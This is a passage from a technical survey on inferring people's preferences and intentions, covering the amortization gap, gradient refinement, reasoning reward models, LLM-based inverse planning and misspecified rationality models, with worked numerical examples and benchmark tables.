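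Their most informative test used short artificial sequences and kept the true generative model fixed, so that only inference could differ. The average negative ELBO was 21.77 nats with an encoder alone, 22.33 with 20 refinement steps from a random starting point, and 20.13 with the semi-amortized method. The lowest possible value was about 19.63, so the semi-amortized method reduced the encoder's excess from 2.1 nats to 0.5, or by about three quarters. This setup resembles an inverse planner with a fixed model of behaviour, although the planner's likelihood may take far more computation to differentiate.

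In the other experiments, the generative model learned at the same time, so the results combine better inference with a better model. On questions and answers from Yahoo, Kim and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts each word better:

| Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Language model with no hidden variable | 61.6 |
| Ordinary variational autoencoder | 62.5 |
| Refinement as in Krishnan and colleagues, 20 steps | 62.7 |
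| Semi-amortized autoencoder, 20 steps | 60.4 |

In a further test, the researchers discarded the ordinary autoencoder's encoder after training and optimized each test case from a random starting point. After 40 steps, perplexity was only 0.4 lower than with the encoder. This autoencoder had undergone posterior collapse, which left almost no amortization gap to close, so the small gain is weak evidence against optimizing each case separately. To prevent collapse, refinement has to start during training.

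Kim and colleagues also tested when refinement helps most, using Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. With a simple decoder, replacing a strong encoder with a weaker one worsened results by 1.8 nats without refinement and 0.4 nats with it. Refinement improved results by 0.3 to 0.4 nats whether the strong encoder trained on a quarter of the images or on all of them, although they had expected it to matter more with fewer training examples. The main drawback is the computation required, since each training example needs repeated passes through the decoder and an estimate of the second derivatives at every step.

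### Learning the update rule

Gradient steps use a fixed rule, and somebody has to choose the step size. Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, replace the rule with a network f that learns how to change the estimate:

ψₜ₊₁ = f( gradient of the ELBO at ψₜ, ψₜ ).

This is still amortized inference because all cases share the network, but the network amortizes the process of improving an answer. It can learn to take large steps in some places and small ones in others. An ordinary encoder is roughly the special case in which the network always takes a single step from the same starting point.

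Marino and colleagues trained such a network with 16 steps per image. On held-out digits, it reached better estimates than standard optimizers in fewer steps, and its estimates stayed stable when it ran for hundreds of steps. In another version, the network received the separate errors that make up the gradient. In the recipe app, these would be the mismatches between the estimate and the user's answers, and between the estimate and the average taste. This version did better when only a few steps were available.

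The gains again depended on the data. Compared with a standard encoder, the iterative method lowered perplexity on news articles from 323 to 285, but it lowered the negative log-likelihood on digits only from 84.14 to 83.84 nats. The log-likelihood, log p(x), depends on the generative model, not the encoder, so these figures show that better inference during training produced a better model. They don't measure how much refinement narrowed the gap.

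### Keeping the intermediate estimates

Ordinary refinement discards every estimate except the last. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2019), in *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference*, keep them all. At step i, their method draws a sample zᵢ from the current distribution qᵢ and calculates a weight,

wᵢ = p(x, zᵢ) / qᵢ(zᵢ).

It then trains the generative model on log( π₀w₀ + π₁w₁ + … + πₖwₖ ), where the π's are positive and sum to 1. Each weight equals p(x) on average, so the expected logarithm of their weighted average can't exceed log p(x), which makes the objective a lower bound, like the ELBO. Shu and colleagues pick one sample at random in proportion to its weighted contribution and update the model with only that sample, to keep training as fast as ordinary refinement.

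They compared log-likelihoods on test images, using ten steps for ordinary refinement and nine for the buffered version:

| Data | Encoder only | Ordinary refinement | Buffered refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | −89.8 | −89.7 | −88.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | −1,733.9 | −1,710.2 | −1,699.4 |
| Photographs of house numbers | −2,202.9 | −2,074.4 | −2,059.6 |

Ordinary refinement made almost no difference on handwritten characters but a large difference on photographs, where Cremer and colleagues had also found the largest amortization gaps.

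Inference was not always easier in the better model. On Omniglot, even after 500 refinement steps, the bound from a single Gaussian fell 1.4 nats short of the log-likelihood for the buffered model, compared with 0.1 nats for the model trained with ordinary refinement. Most of this shortfall is presumably approximation gap, which more steps can't remove. Someone who needed an accurate posterior over a user's tastes would have to use a more flexible family of distributions as well as refining the estimate.

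Inference is harder when the hidden state changes over time, as when a person switches goals partway through a walk. *Adaptive Path-Integral Autoencoder* (Ha, Park and colleagues, 2018) refines an estimate of the whole path of hidden states. It turns inference into the control problem of finding the smallest pushes that make a simulated path fit the observations. The encoder provides the initial pushes, and each round of refinement simulates many paths, gives more weight to those that fit well, and adjusts the pushes. The computation grows in proportion to both the number of paths and the number of rounds. In an inverse planner, a method like this would bring back some of the repeated planning that amortized inference avoids.

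### Can a less precise encoder generalize better?

*Amortized Inference Regularization* recommends restricting the encoder to prevent overfitting, and tests one way to do this, which is to add random noise to the encoder's input during training. The noise forces the encoder to give similar answers for similar inputs. In the idealized case the paper analyses, the best encoder outputs a weighted average of the exact answers for the training examples, with the most weight on examples close to the input. More noise spreads the weights more evenly, until every input gets the same answer.

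In a system that infers what people want, averaging over similar users would make an estimate less sensitive to chance variation in one person's answers, but it would also pull the estimate for someone with unusual tastes towards their neighbours' estimates. If a user's exact estimate is 3, their neighbours' is 1, and the neighbours together get 60% of the weight, the smoothed estimate is 1.8.

The paper tested the idea on three fairly small sets of images. The table shows results on test images when half of the training objective used noisy inputs. The gap here is the total shortfall of the ELBO, so it includes the approximation gap:

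| Data | Negative log-likelihood, ordinary | With noise | Gap, ordinary | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 86.9 | 86.5 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| Omniglot | 110.3 | 109.3 | 12.0 | 12.6 |
| Caltech silhouettes | 109.1 | 108.6 | 28.9 | 23.4 |

The generative model improved on all three datasets, but inference improved on only two. On Omniglot, where the model improved most, the gap grew slightly. A smoother encoder can therefore help a model generalize without making inference on new images more accurate.

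The paper also repeated a test by Cremer and colleagues, who had found that a larger encoder overfitted but did little harm to the generative model. On MNIST, a larger encoder raised the gap on test images from 8.5 to 11.3 nats and worsened the log-likelihood by 0.5 nats. Encoder overfitting can therefore damage the generative model as well as the inference. Shu and colleagues saw a related effect when training with refinement. A version of their method with less noisy gradients fitted the Omniglot training images better but did worse on new ones.

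These results are a reason for caution about closing the gap during training, especially when a decoder has to learn from a small number of users how people differ. They are a weaker objection to refinement after training. An overfitted encoder gives a bad starting estimate for a new person, but refinement can then correct it using that person's own evidence. If the model of behaviour is fixed in advance, refinement can't make that model overfit. A system could also train a smooth encoder and refine its estimates later.

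### Refining an estimate of someone's values

Xu and colleagues built VISTA to make a language model answer as a particular person would. They cite the amortization gap as their reason for refining the estimate. VISTA extends Variational Preference Learning to survey answers and adds the swap-based guidance loss to prevent collapse.

The encoder takes in the statements that a person chose, such as "religion is important in my life", and outputs a mean and a variance for each of 32 numbers. A decoder uses these numbers to score the possible answers to other questions. VISTA then freezes the decoder and takes 100 gradient steps on the person's mean μ, minimizing

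(prediction error on the person's own answers) + (λ/2) × ‖μ − μ₀‖²,

where μ₀ is the encoder's estimate and the second term penalizes moving away from it. During training, Xu and colleagues alternate between refining each person's mean and updating the decoder to work with the refined means. Finally, another network turns the estimate into a vector that they add to the internal activity of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model whose own weights stay fixed.

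They used three sources of data:

- **World Values Survey:** 5,652 respondents in the United States and Britain each answered about 130 of 226 questions on subjects such as religion, politics and immigration. Of these respondents, 848 were in the test set.
- **PrimeX:** 858 Americans answered about 46 questions, of which 18 concerned general beliefs about the world and the rest opinions on medicine, science and risk.
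- **Food2D:** Simulated users chose between answers to questions about food. Two numbers describe each user's taste, one for spicy food and one for vegetarian food. Choices are so noisy that even someone who knew the user's exact taste could predict only 66% of them.

Xu and colleagues compared the estimates with those of two other user models. PAL represents a person as a mixture of learned prototypes, and LoRe represents a person's reward as a weighted sum of shared reward functions. The table shows how accurately each model predicted held-out answers, and how many percentage points it lost when it received someone else's profile instead:

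| Data | Accuracy, VISTA | PAL | LoRe | Loss with another profile, VISTA | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food2D | 62.5% | 60.0% | 59.1% | 11.4 | 9.3 | 8.4 |
| World Values Survey | 78.9% | 78.0% | 75.9% | 8.7 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| PrimeX, from beliefs only | 63.2% | 63.1% | 62.5% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| PrimeX, from beliefs and opinions | 63.7% | 63.8% | 63.2% | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

VISTA led on Food2D and the World Values Survey and roughly tied with PAL on PrimeX. Xu and colleagues emphasize the user-specific gain, which is how much accuracy drops when the model is given another user's profile. On the World Values Survey, VISTA led PAL by 2.1 points on this measure but only 0.9 points in accuracy. The other 1.2 points came from VISTA doing worse than PAL with another user's profile.

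None of these comparisons shows how much refinement itself helps. VISTA differs from PAL and LoRe in its encoder, decoder and training objective, and Xu and colleagues report no version that skips the 100 steps.

On World Values Survey questions where a respondent disagreed with the majority, the language model matched the respondent 40.7% of the time when steered by VISTA's profile and 43.0% when steered by PAL's. On PrimeX, it matched 24.4% of the time with VISTA's profile and 19.1% with PAL's. If refinement mainly helped unusual people whose profiles a shared encoder gets wrong, we might expect VISTA to lead on both surveys. This is only a hint, because the answers came from the steered language model and so depend on more than the estimate.

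Much of the error also arises after inference. On the World Values Survey, VISTA's decoder predicted 78.9% of held-out answers, but the language model it steered got only 64.9% right. The language model still got 63.3% right when given an average profile instead of the person's own. Even a perfect estimate of someone's values would have limited benefit if the language model used it so little.

Food2D would be a good way to measure what refinement adds. The simulator's choice rule is known and a taste is only two numbers, so researchers could calculate the exact posterior on a fine grid and compare its predictions with VISTA's before and after the 100 refinement steps. If the encoder's predictions were already close to the exact ones, there would be little gap for refinement to close.

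### When refinement makes an estimate worse

In the recipe app, refinement improved the estimate even for the user with one answer, because the ELBO includes the prior. Many ways of adapting a model to one person leave out the prior and fit only the person's answers. If the app did that, its estimate for a user whose only answer was 2 would move from 1.0 to 2.0, farther from the exact posterior mean of 0.4.

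VISTA's penalty guards against this, but unlike a prior, it pulls the mean towards the encoder's estimate. That estimate already reflects the person's answers, so the objective counts them twice. Suppose the recipe app had a perfect encoder that gave the user with one answer the correct estimate of 0.4. Refining that estimate with an objective like VISTA's, with λ = 1, would move it to 0.72. A penalty of the same strength centred on the population average would leave it at 0.4. A larger λ reduces the double counting but also prevents refinement from correcting a bad encoder. Because Xu and colleagues retrain the decoder on refined estimates, it may learn to compensate for some of the overshoot.

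The danger is greater with choices than with ratings. Suppose a person's true weight on some feature is 1, so that they choose the option with more of it 73% of the time. They will choose it three times in a row with probability 0.39. Fitting those three choices alone would push the estimated weight up without limit, since a higher weight always makes them more probable. Starting from a correct encoder estimate of 1, the penalty changes the result as follows:

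| Penalty λ | Refined weight | Predicted chance of the same choice next time |
|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 1.00 | 73% |
| 1 | 1.53 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 2.77 | 94% |
| 0 | No limit | Approaches 100% with more steps |

Xu and colleagues say that their penalty limits overfitting when a person has given few answers, but they don't test this. The claim matters because VISTA is designed to ask few questions. On the World Values Survey, it chose which questions to ask and stopped after about eight of 131, which gave it 94% of the accuracy gain available from a person's full set of answers. While choosing questions, it updates its estimate with a single pass through the encoder, so refinement doesn't affect what it asks or when it stops.

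On PrimeX, where the encoder came from a different survey, they added another safeguard by moving every person's estimate part of the way towards the average. They chose how far by testing on separate respondents. This can correct estimates that are too extreme on average, but it applies the same correction to everybody, so it can't distinguish someone with extreme views from someone whose few answers happened to look extreme.

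Refinement can make an estimate worse when the model underestimates the noise in people's answers. If the recipe app assumed a noise variance of 1 when the real variance was 4, full refinement with the correct prior would turn a single answer of 2 into an estimate of 1.0 instead of 0.4. An encoder trained on people with known tastes could have learned from the data how little to trust one answer. Refining its estimate under the wrong noise model would undo that benefit, with more steps bringing the estimate closer to the incorrect 1.0.

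## Do judges that reason longer, or plan explicitly, infer intent better?

Gradient-based refinement adjusts an estimate of the person, which an ordinary reward model doesn't have. There are two other ways to use more computation on a single case. A reward model can write out its reasoning, or combine several judgements, before it gives a score. Or a system can list a person's possible goals and use a language model to estimate how well each one explains what the person did. Reasoning first often helps on questions with a checkable answer, but its effect on questions of taste is inconsistent. Explicit planning has greatly improved results on questions about people's goals, partly through a better model of what people know.

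### How a reward model reasons before it scores

A generative reward model is a language model that writes its judgement as text. In *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), the model reads a prompt and two answers, reasons at length, and then names the better answer. It is trained by reinforcement learning, without examples of good reasoning. The reward is +1 for picking the answer labelled as better in the training data and −1 for picking the other.

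In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) add more structure. Their model first classifies the prompt. If the prompt involves mathematics, code or logic, the model solves the problem itself and checks both answers against its solution. If the prompt is ordinary chat, the model writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and compares the answers on each criterion.

For a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40% and chose the answer with fewer but more typical symptoms. A version trained only with reinforcement learning gave most weight to relevance and chose the longer list, which included atypical symptoms. A rubric like this is a guess about what the person asking would care about, and it is the same guess for everyone who sends that prompt.

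*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model that writes its own principles, critiques each answer against them, and scores each answer from 1 to 10. To use more computation, it repeats this process up to 32 times, with the answers in a different order, and adds up the scores. In another version, a second network estimates which judgements are sound, and only the half it rates highest count towards the total.

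### Accuracy compared with a single pass

*Reward Reasoning Model* includes a direct comparison. The researchers trained a second judge from the same starting model and on the same data, but made it give its verdict immediately. The table shows how often each judge picked the preferred answer on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models:

| Type of question | Immediate, 7 billion | Reasoning, 7 billion | Immediate, 32 billion | Reasoning, 32 billion | Reasoning with 16 votes, 32 billion |
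|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 94.7% | 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 69.7% | 70.4% | 85.1% | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| Safety | 85.5% | 80.7% | 89.5% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| Mathematics and code | 79.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| Overall | 80.2% | 82.2% | 90.4% | 91.2% | 91.9% |

Nearly all the benefit was in mathematics and code. On difficult chat questions, the larger reasoning judge scored 4 points lower than the judge that answered immediately, or about 18 of 456 questions. Using sixteen votes instead of one took 16 times as much compute and raised the larger judge's overall accuracy by only 0.7 points.

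RM-R1's results are more favourable to reasoning outside mathematics. Chen and colleagues compared it with a model of the same size, trained on the same data to give only the answer. RM-R1 scored slightly higher on RewardBench (91.4% against 90.9%), but the gap was larger on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness in everyday situations (73.0% against 65.9%). Only RM-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning. In a smaller comparison without it, reasoning still raised the RMB score from 66.9% to 72.0%, so reinforcement learning doesn't explain most of the gain.

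DeepSeek-GRM shows yet another pattern. Liu and colleagues compared it with a scalar Bradley–Terry model built on the same 27-billion-parameter network with compatible training data:

| Benchmark | Scalar model, one pass | One written judgement | 32 judgements | 32 judgements, better half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7% | 86.0% | 88.5% | 90.4% |
| RMB | 57.9% | 69.0% | 69.0% | 70.3% |
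| Human preferences (PPE) | 68.3% | 64.7% | 65.3% | 67.2% |
| Questions with a verifiable answer (PPE) | 66.7% | 59.8% | 60.4% | 63.2% |
| Average | 68.6% | 69.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% |

In this comparison, the single-pass model did best on verifiable questions, where *Reward Reasoning Model* found the largest benefit from reasoning. The results probably differ because the judges in *Reward Reasoning Model* started from a model that could already solve problems step by step, whereas DeepSeek-GRM started from an ordinary chat model and wrote critiques. Liu and colleagues suggest that their model needs stronger reasoning to check such answers properly.

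The result on human preferences matters more for inferring intent. Even with 32 judgements and a filter, DeepSeek-GRM predicted people's choices slightly worse than a single pass of the scalar model. A scalar model can learn from thousands of comparisons that people tend to like a certain style, but a written critique may leave this out because the style is hard to describe.

Voting over several judgements also has a limit, because it removes random variation but strengthens any consistent leaning, including a consistent misreading of what users want. If a judge picks the answer a user wants 60% of the time on one kind of prompt, a majority of five independent judgements would pick it 68% of the time. On prompts where the judge picks it only 40% of the time, the majority would pick it 32% of the time. Some of the random variation also comes from sampling. DeepSeek-GRM averaged 67.9% with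 one randomly sampled judgement and 69.9% when it always wrote the most probable next word, which recovers most of the gain from voting while still using only one judgement.

### When longer reasoning changes little

The comparisons above used models from 2024 and early 2025, and gains from reasoning seem to shrink as judges improve. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges with and without reasoning on the work of agents that operate a computer. Reasoning helped every judge, but the gain fell from 2.8 percentage points for the weakest to 0.4 for the strongest. Many of the remaining errors came from missing evidence. The judges saw only the last five screenshots, which often aren't enough to confirm that an agent completed a long task, and accuracy fell from 76% to 57% on tasks of more than 16 steps.

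*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that raising Gemini 3.1 Pro from its default setting to high reasoning left its agreement with the reference grades at 84.0%. Ten verdicts changed, but as many became wrong as became right. Reasoning rose from about 2,400 to 10,400 tokens per proof, and the cost of 200 gradings rose from $7.07 to $28.61. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, going from minimal to maximal reasoning raised agreement from 72% to 84%. Gemini was already reasoning at its default setting, so its result shows that the benefit had levelled off by then. The result is little evidence of how accurate Gemini would be if it gave a verdict immediately.

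*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared the same judges with reasoning on and off, and found that the trade-off between accuracy and computation varied between subjects and benchmarks. It therefore proposes deciding case by case whether a judge should reason, since reasoning is wasted when the judge would reach the same verdict without it.

Tests of theory of mind give similarly mixed results. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same series. The reasoning models did better on the ToMBench benchmark, but worse in every pairing on ToMATO and in most pairings on HiToM. The paired models also differ in training, so their scores don't isolate the effect of reasoning on a particular question.

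*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises with the length of reasoning and then falls, and that wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning than correct ones. The second finding is weak evidence that length causes errors, because hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more errors. The survey also describes models that reach a correct answer, fail to recognize it, and keep reasoning.

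### Inverse planning with a language model

Explicit inverse planning uses the extra computation to follow a fixed procedure. *MMToM-QA* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 600 questions about people looking for objects in a simulated home. Half are about what the person believes and half about their goal, and each has two possible answers. The paper also introduced a method, BIP-ALM, which turns video and text into a symbolic description of the scene, then uses a fine-tuned language model to estimate how likely the person's actions would be under each answer. *MuMA-ToM* (2024) extended this approach to scenes with several people, who may be helping or misleading each other.

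Both methods need a researcher to specify which mental states matter. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automated that choice. One of their examples concerns Kavya, a florist who sees fresh roses in her shop. While she isn't looking, a monkey damages them, and she then starts arranging a bouquet with the roses. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. AutoToM proceeds as follows:

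1. A language model extracts the observable facts from the story, such as the state of the roses and Kavya's action.
2. It proposes a minimal set of variables. Here these are the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believes.
3. It suggests a few possible values for each hidden variable and discards implausible ones.
4. It estimates each conditional probability, such as how likely Kavya is to hold a belief given what she observed. The program multiplies these and sums over the hidden variables that the question doesn't ask about, which gives a posterior.
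5. If the result is too uncertain, the program adds another variable or an earlier moment in the story and repeats the calculation.

With the minimal model, the probability that Kavya believes the roses are fresh is 0.50. AutoToM then adds her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet. Suppose the language model estimates that someone with this goal would use the roses with probability 0.9 if she believed they were fresh and 0.1 if she believed they were damaged. Bayes' rule then raises the probability that Kavya believes they are fresh to 0.90.

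GPT-4o answered 44.0% of the MMToM-QA questions correctly by itself and 75.5% with AutoToM. Across five benchmarks, AutoToM raised GPT-4o's average from 63.4% to 80.9%. Models that researchers specified by hand did only slightly better, at 82.7%.

AutoToM still relies on fast guesses. Zhang and colleagues compare how it generates hypotheses to amortized inference, and they report that it sometimes generates irrelevant ones or misjudges likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar. A version that used every moment in the story took more computation but was less accurate. Extra evidence never makes exact inference less accurate on average, so the language model's likelihoods must have been unreliable.

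### Have newer models closed the difference?

Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, tested a later model, GPT-5.4, and a new method called PIP-ToM. PIP-ToM keeps a separate record of what each person in a scene could have seen, heard or done. It raises or lowers the language model's likelihoods according to whether that record supports each hypothesis. The results on MMToM-QA were as follows:

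| | Questions about beliefs | Questions about goals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 55.7% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o with AutoToM | 96.7% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o with PIP-ToM | 99.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 98.0% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with PIP-ToM | 99.7% | 91.3% |
| People | 97.5% | 88.5% |

The newer model closed the gap on beliefs but not on goals, where its direct answers were no better than guessing. On the other two benchmarks, the advantage of PIP-ToM over direct answers fell from 29 and 45 points with GPT-4o to about 9 points with GPT-5.4. Models stronger than GPT-5.4 are now available, so the remaining gap on goals may have shrunk too.

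On goal questions in which the person had revised a belief, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, was right 1.3% of the time when it answered directly and 85.3% of the time with PIP-ToM. Each question had two options, so reversing its direct answers would have made 98.7% of them correct. The model was using information that distinguishes the two goals but consistently drew the wrong conclusion from it, and voting would not correct that error.

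Computation alone can't explain PIP-ToM's advantage over AutoToM. With GPT-4o, PIP-ToM used 7,000 tokens per MMToM-QA question against AutoToM's 8,000, and its overall accuracy was 95% against 83%. A controlled test by Liao and colleagues suggests that the advantage comes from PIP-ToM's separate records of what each person knows. In their stories, someone moves an object with or without another person seeing it. Without the records, PIP-ToM correctly inferred the belief of a person who hadn't seen the move in only 22% of cases, and every error treated that person as knowing where the object really was. With the records, accuracy rose to 99%. The errors came from a false assumption about the person's knowledge, which is misspecification, so a more exact calculation under the same assumption would have repeated them.

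These tests score only the chosen answer, but an assistant often also needs the probability of each possible answer. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes CLIPS, a method for handling ambiguous requests. When a person asks for "the red key" and there are several, CLIPS infers the person's goal from their words and actions, then takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

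Suppose goal A has probability 0.7 and goal B has 0.3. Fetching key 1 leads to a total of 6 steps if the goal is A and 20 if it is B, while fetching key 2 leads to 12 steps for A and 5 for B. The expected costs are

key 1: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 20 = 10.2 steps,

key 2: 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 5 = 9.9 steps.

Key 2 is the better choice even though goal A is more likely. An overconfident method that gave A a probability of 0.95 would choose key 1, which would appear to take 6.7 steps. A two-choice benchmark would count both estimates as the same answer because both favor A.

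Explicit planning can also be used to train a faster model. *MindZero* (2026) trains a language model to propose mental states and rewards it when they make the observed actions likely. The reward also includes the prior probability of each proposal and an entropy term, so it closely resembles the ELBO. The trained model's inference is amortized, so it can reintroduce an amortization gap.

### Does either method count as refinement?

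Each step of gradient-based refinement is meant to raise the ELBO, but the individual steps of written reasoning have no such objective. Training rewards only the final verdict, so an intermediate sentence may improve the estimate, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

Some of the training data consist of justifications for a known answer. To give RM-R1 examples of good reasoning, Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge pairs of answers. About a quarter of its judgements were wrong, so they gave those cases to OpenAI's o3 with the correct verdict and had it rewrite the reasoning to match. Liu and colleagues also showed their model the correct verdict for some examples, and noticed that the model then sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques. Removing these examples from the first training stage lowered the average score from 68.8% to 68.0%, while removing the examples without the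 verdict lowered it to 67.4%. A model trained on such text could learn to form a quick impression and then defend it.

There is also evidence that reasoning improves verdicts. The judges in *Reward Reasoning Model* outscored the immediate judges by 7 to 10 points on mathematics and code, which would be unlikely if they only defended their first impressions. One published excerpt resembles an informal search over intents. The judge considers whether the user's instruction meant exponentiation or multiplication, works out the right answer for each reading, and settles on multiplication after first leaning towards exponentiation.

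Most of these comparisons can't measure an amortization gap because they change the network as well as the amount of computation. The immediate and reasoning judges in *Reward Reasoning Model* have different weights. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they increased the token limit from 512 to 8,192, but they trained a separate model for each limit. *Reward Reasoning Model* also varied the limit for judges that were already trained, and longer limits helped at all three model sizes. However, interrupting a judge that has learned to reason at length may understate how accurate quick answers could be.

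Explicit planning comes closer to refinement, because for a fixed set of variables it has a definite target, the posterior. Considering more hypotheses can bring the answer closer to that target. But AutoToM also changes the variables as it goes, and so changes the model that defines the target. It chooses between models by maximizing

utility = −(entropy of the posterior) − α × (number of hidden variables),

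where α sets the penalty for complexity. This rewards confidence, whether or not the confidence is justified. By contrast, the ELBO includes the entropy of q with a plus sign, which discourages more certainty than the evidence supports. If a person's actions fit two goals equally well, the right posterior is 0.5 for each, but AutoToM treats that result as a reason to keep changing the model. In the florist example, its threshold for stopping is a utility of −0.693. With a complexity penalty of 0.04, it would accept an answer once one of two options reached a probability of about 0.64.

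### What a clean test needs

A clean test would keep one model's weights fixed, use a task whose exact posterior is known, and measure the error as computation grows. Accuracy is too coarse a measure. In the café example, where the exact posterior is 0.65, a network that returned 0.75 had an error of 0.024 nats. If reasoning moved its answer to 0.95, the error would grow to 0.26 nats, about eleven times as much, but accuracy would not change because the café would still be the most likely destination.

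The protein problems that Filbry and colleagues used meet most of these conditions, but their experiment compared ways of answering rather than a series of increasing budgets.

The flight-booking task from Tsvilodub and colleagues would allow a similar test on preferences, because an exact Bayesian assistant can compute the correct posterior after each round. Researchers could give one model the user's past choices and limit its reasoning to 0, 250, 1,000 or 4,000 tokens. At each limit, the model would report a probability for each possible set of preferences. Averaging repeated reports would separate random variation, which voting can remove, from consistent error.

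Two further conditions would help to identify the cause of any error that remains:

- **With and without the choice rule.** In one version, the prompt would state the prior and the Boltzmann rule that the simulated users follow. If the error approaches zero only in that version, the model can do the calculation but has the wrong model of people.
- **With a wrong first answer.** Researchers could insert an incorrect estimate at the start of the model's reasoning. A model that refines its estimates should move away from it as the budget grows, while one that mainly justifies first guesses should write more text and keep the same answer.

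## What errors would remain if the inference were exact?

More computation per case can at best produce the exact posterior of the assumed model of behaviour, and that posterior can still be wrong about people. Suppose a person on the street takes three steps east, and the café and the library were equally likely destinations beforehand. At β = 2, each step multiplies the odds on the café by exp(2) = 7.39, so the posterior is 0.998. At β = 0.5, each step multiplies the odds by only 1.65, and the posterior is 0.82. If people choose at β = 0.5, about 18% of those who take three steps east want the library, while an observer who assumes β = 2 expects about 0.25%.

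Closing the amortization gap can then make an estimate worse, as in the recipe app with the wrong noise variance. If a network trained with β = 2 returns 0.90 for this walker, replacing it with exact inference moves the estimate to 0.998, farther from the correct 0.82.

### Overestimating how reliably people choose

A wrong β can also change which goal looks more likely. For the person who goes to the café one day in five, the posterior probability that they are going there after one step east is 0.65 at β = 2 but 0.29 at β = 0.5.

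Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied this error without amortization by computing the exact posterior over 1,000 candidate reward functions in small grid worlds. When simulated people chose much less reliably than the default rationality level (β = 1) implied, the inferred rewards led to poor plans. Fitting β to each kind of feedback worked about as well as using the true value.

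Underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it. If a person never makes a mistake, the true reward is among the best explanations of their choices at any β. But a single mistake counts against the true reward, and the penalty grows exponentially with β. A step worth 1 less than the alternative has probability 0.38 at β = 0.5, 0.12 at β = 2 and 0.007 at β = 5. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side.

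To fit β, the researchers asked people to pursue assigned goals. In a study with seven people, the fitted β improved inference from demonstrations, which slippery controls had made difficult, and didn't make inference from comparisons worse, which were easy. But a better β can't fix every wrong model. When simulated people overestimated the chance of good outcomes, the fitted β did no better than the default.

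### Can a small error in the model cause a large error in the reward?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, used a deliberately contrived example to prove that a small error in the model of a person's behavior can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In the example, a person picks a number from 0 to 1, and a reward parameter θ determines whether low or high numbers are better. The observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, sees the person choose 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, and when θ is that low, this person is a billion times more likely than the model implies to pick a number in a tiny interval around 1.

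If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, the person picks a number inside it less than 0.1% of the time, so their overall behaviour hardly differs from the model. But the inferred θ is about as wrong as it can be. The general theorem is that, for any dataset and any assumed model with continuous actions, there is a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

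The proof places the person's bias at exactly the actions in the dataset. Such a person would seldom take those actions, so an observer would rarely see the data that cause the error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also prove a more encouraging result:

E[ ‖inferred θ − true θ‖² ] ≤ (2 / c) × E[ KL( true behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour ) ].

This bound requires that a single reward fit the data best and that the log-probability of each action be strongly concave in θ, with c measuring how strongly it curves. Roughly, the second condition means that raising θ must not make an action less attractive and then more attractive again. Even simple problems can break it. In one 3×3 grid, moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

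If c = 0.5 and the divergence is 0.02 nats, the typical error in θ is at most 0.28. The bound applies to the squared error, so halving that maximum requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

The guarantee can be too loose to use. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan bound the divergence for a person who discounts the future at a different rate from the one assumed. Their bound depends on the number of actions, the largest reward and both discount factors. Their grid worlds have five actions, a goal worth 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. If a person there used 0.97 instead, the bound would be 500 nats.

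The experiments are therefore better evidence than the bound. In three grid worlds, simulated people either discounted the future too heavily or underestimated the chance of slipping. In Lunar Lander, they misjudged the engines or were still learning to fly. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually as their behaviour moved away from the assumed model. The researchers also trained a network to imitate ten real players. As they moved the assumed model step by step from a near-optimal pilot towards this imitation, the error fell.

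Each experiment had only one unknown number, either the reward at the goal or the position of the landing pad, which left little room for a reward to explain the behaviour well and still be badly wrong. The steps in this test also led straight towards the truth, and real improvements to a model of people may not.

### Which wrong assumptions are tolerable?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which false models of behaviour still lead to a useful reward when the observer has unlimited data. Boltzmann rationality turns out to be fairly forgiving:

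| What the observer gets wrong | What the inferred reward still gets right |
|---|---|
| Only the value of β | The ranking of all policies |
| The pattern of mistakes, if every action remains possible and the best ones are the most likely | The best policies |
| The discount factor, or how actions change the world | No guarantee |

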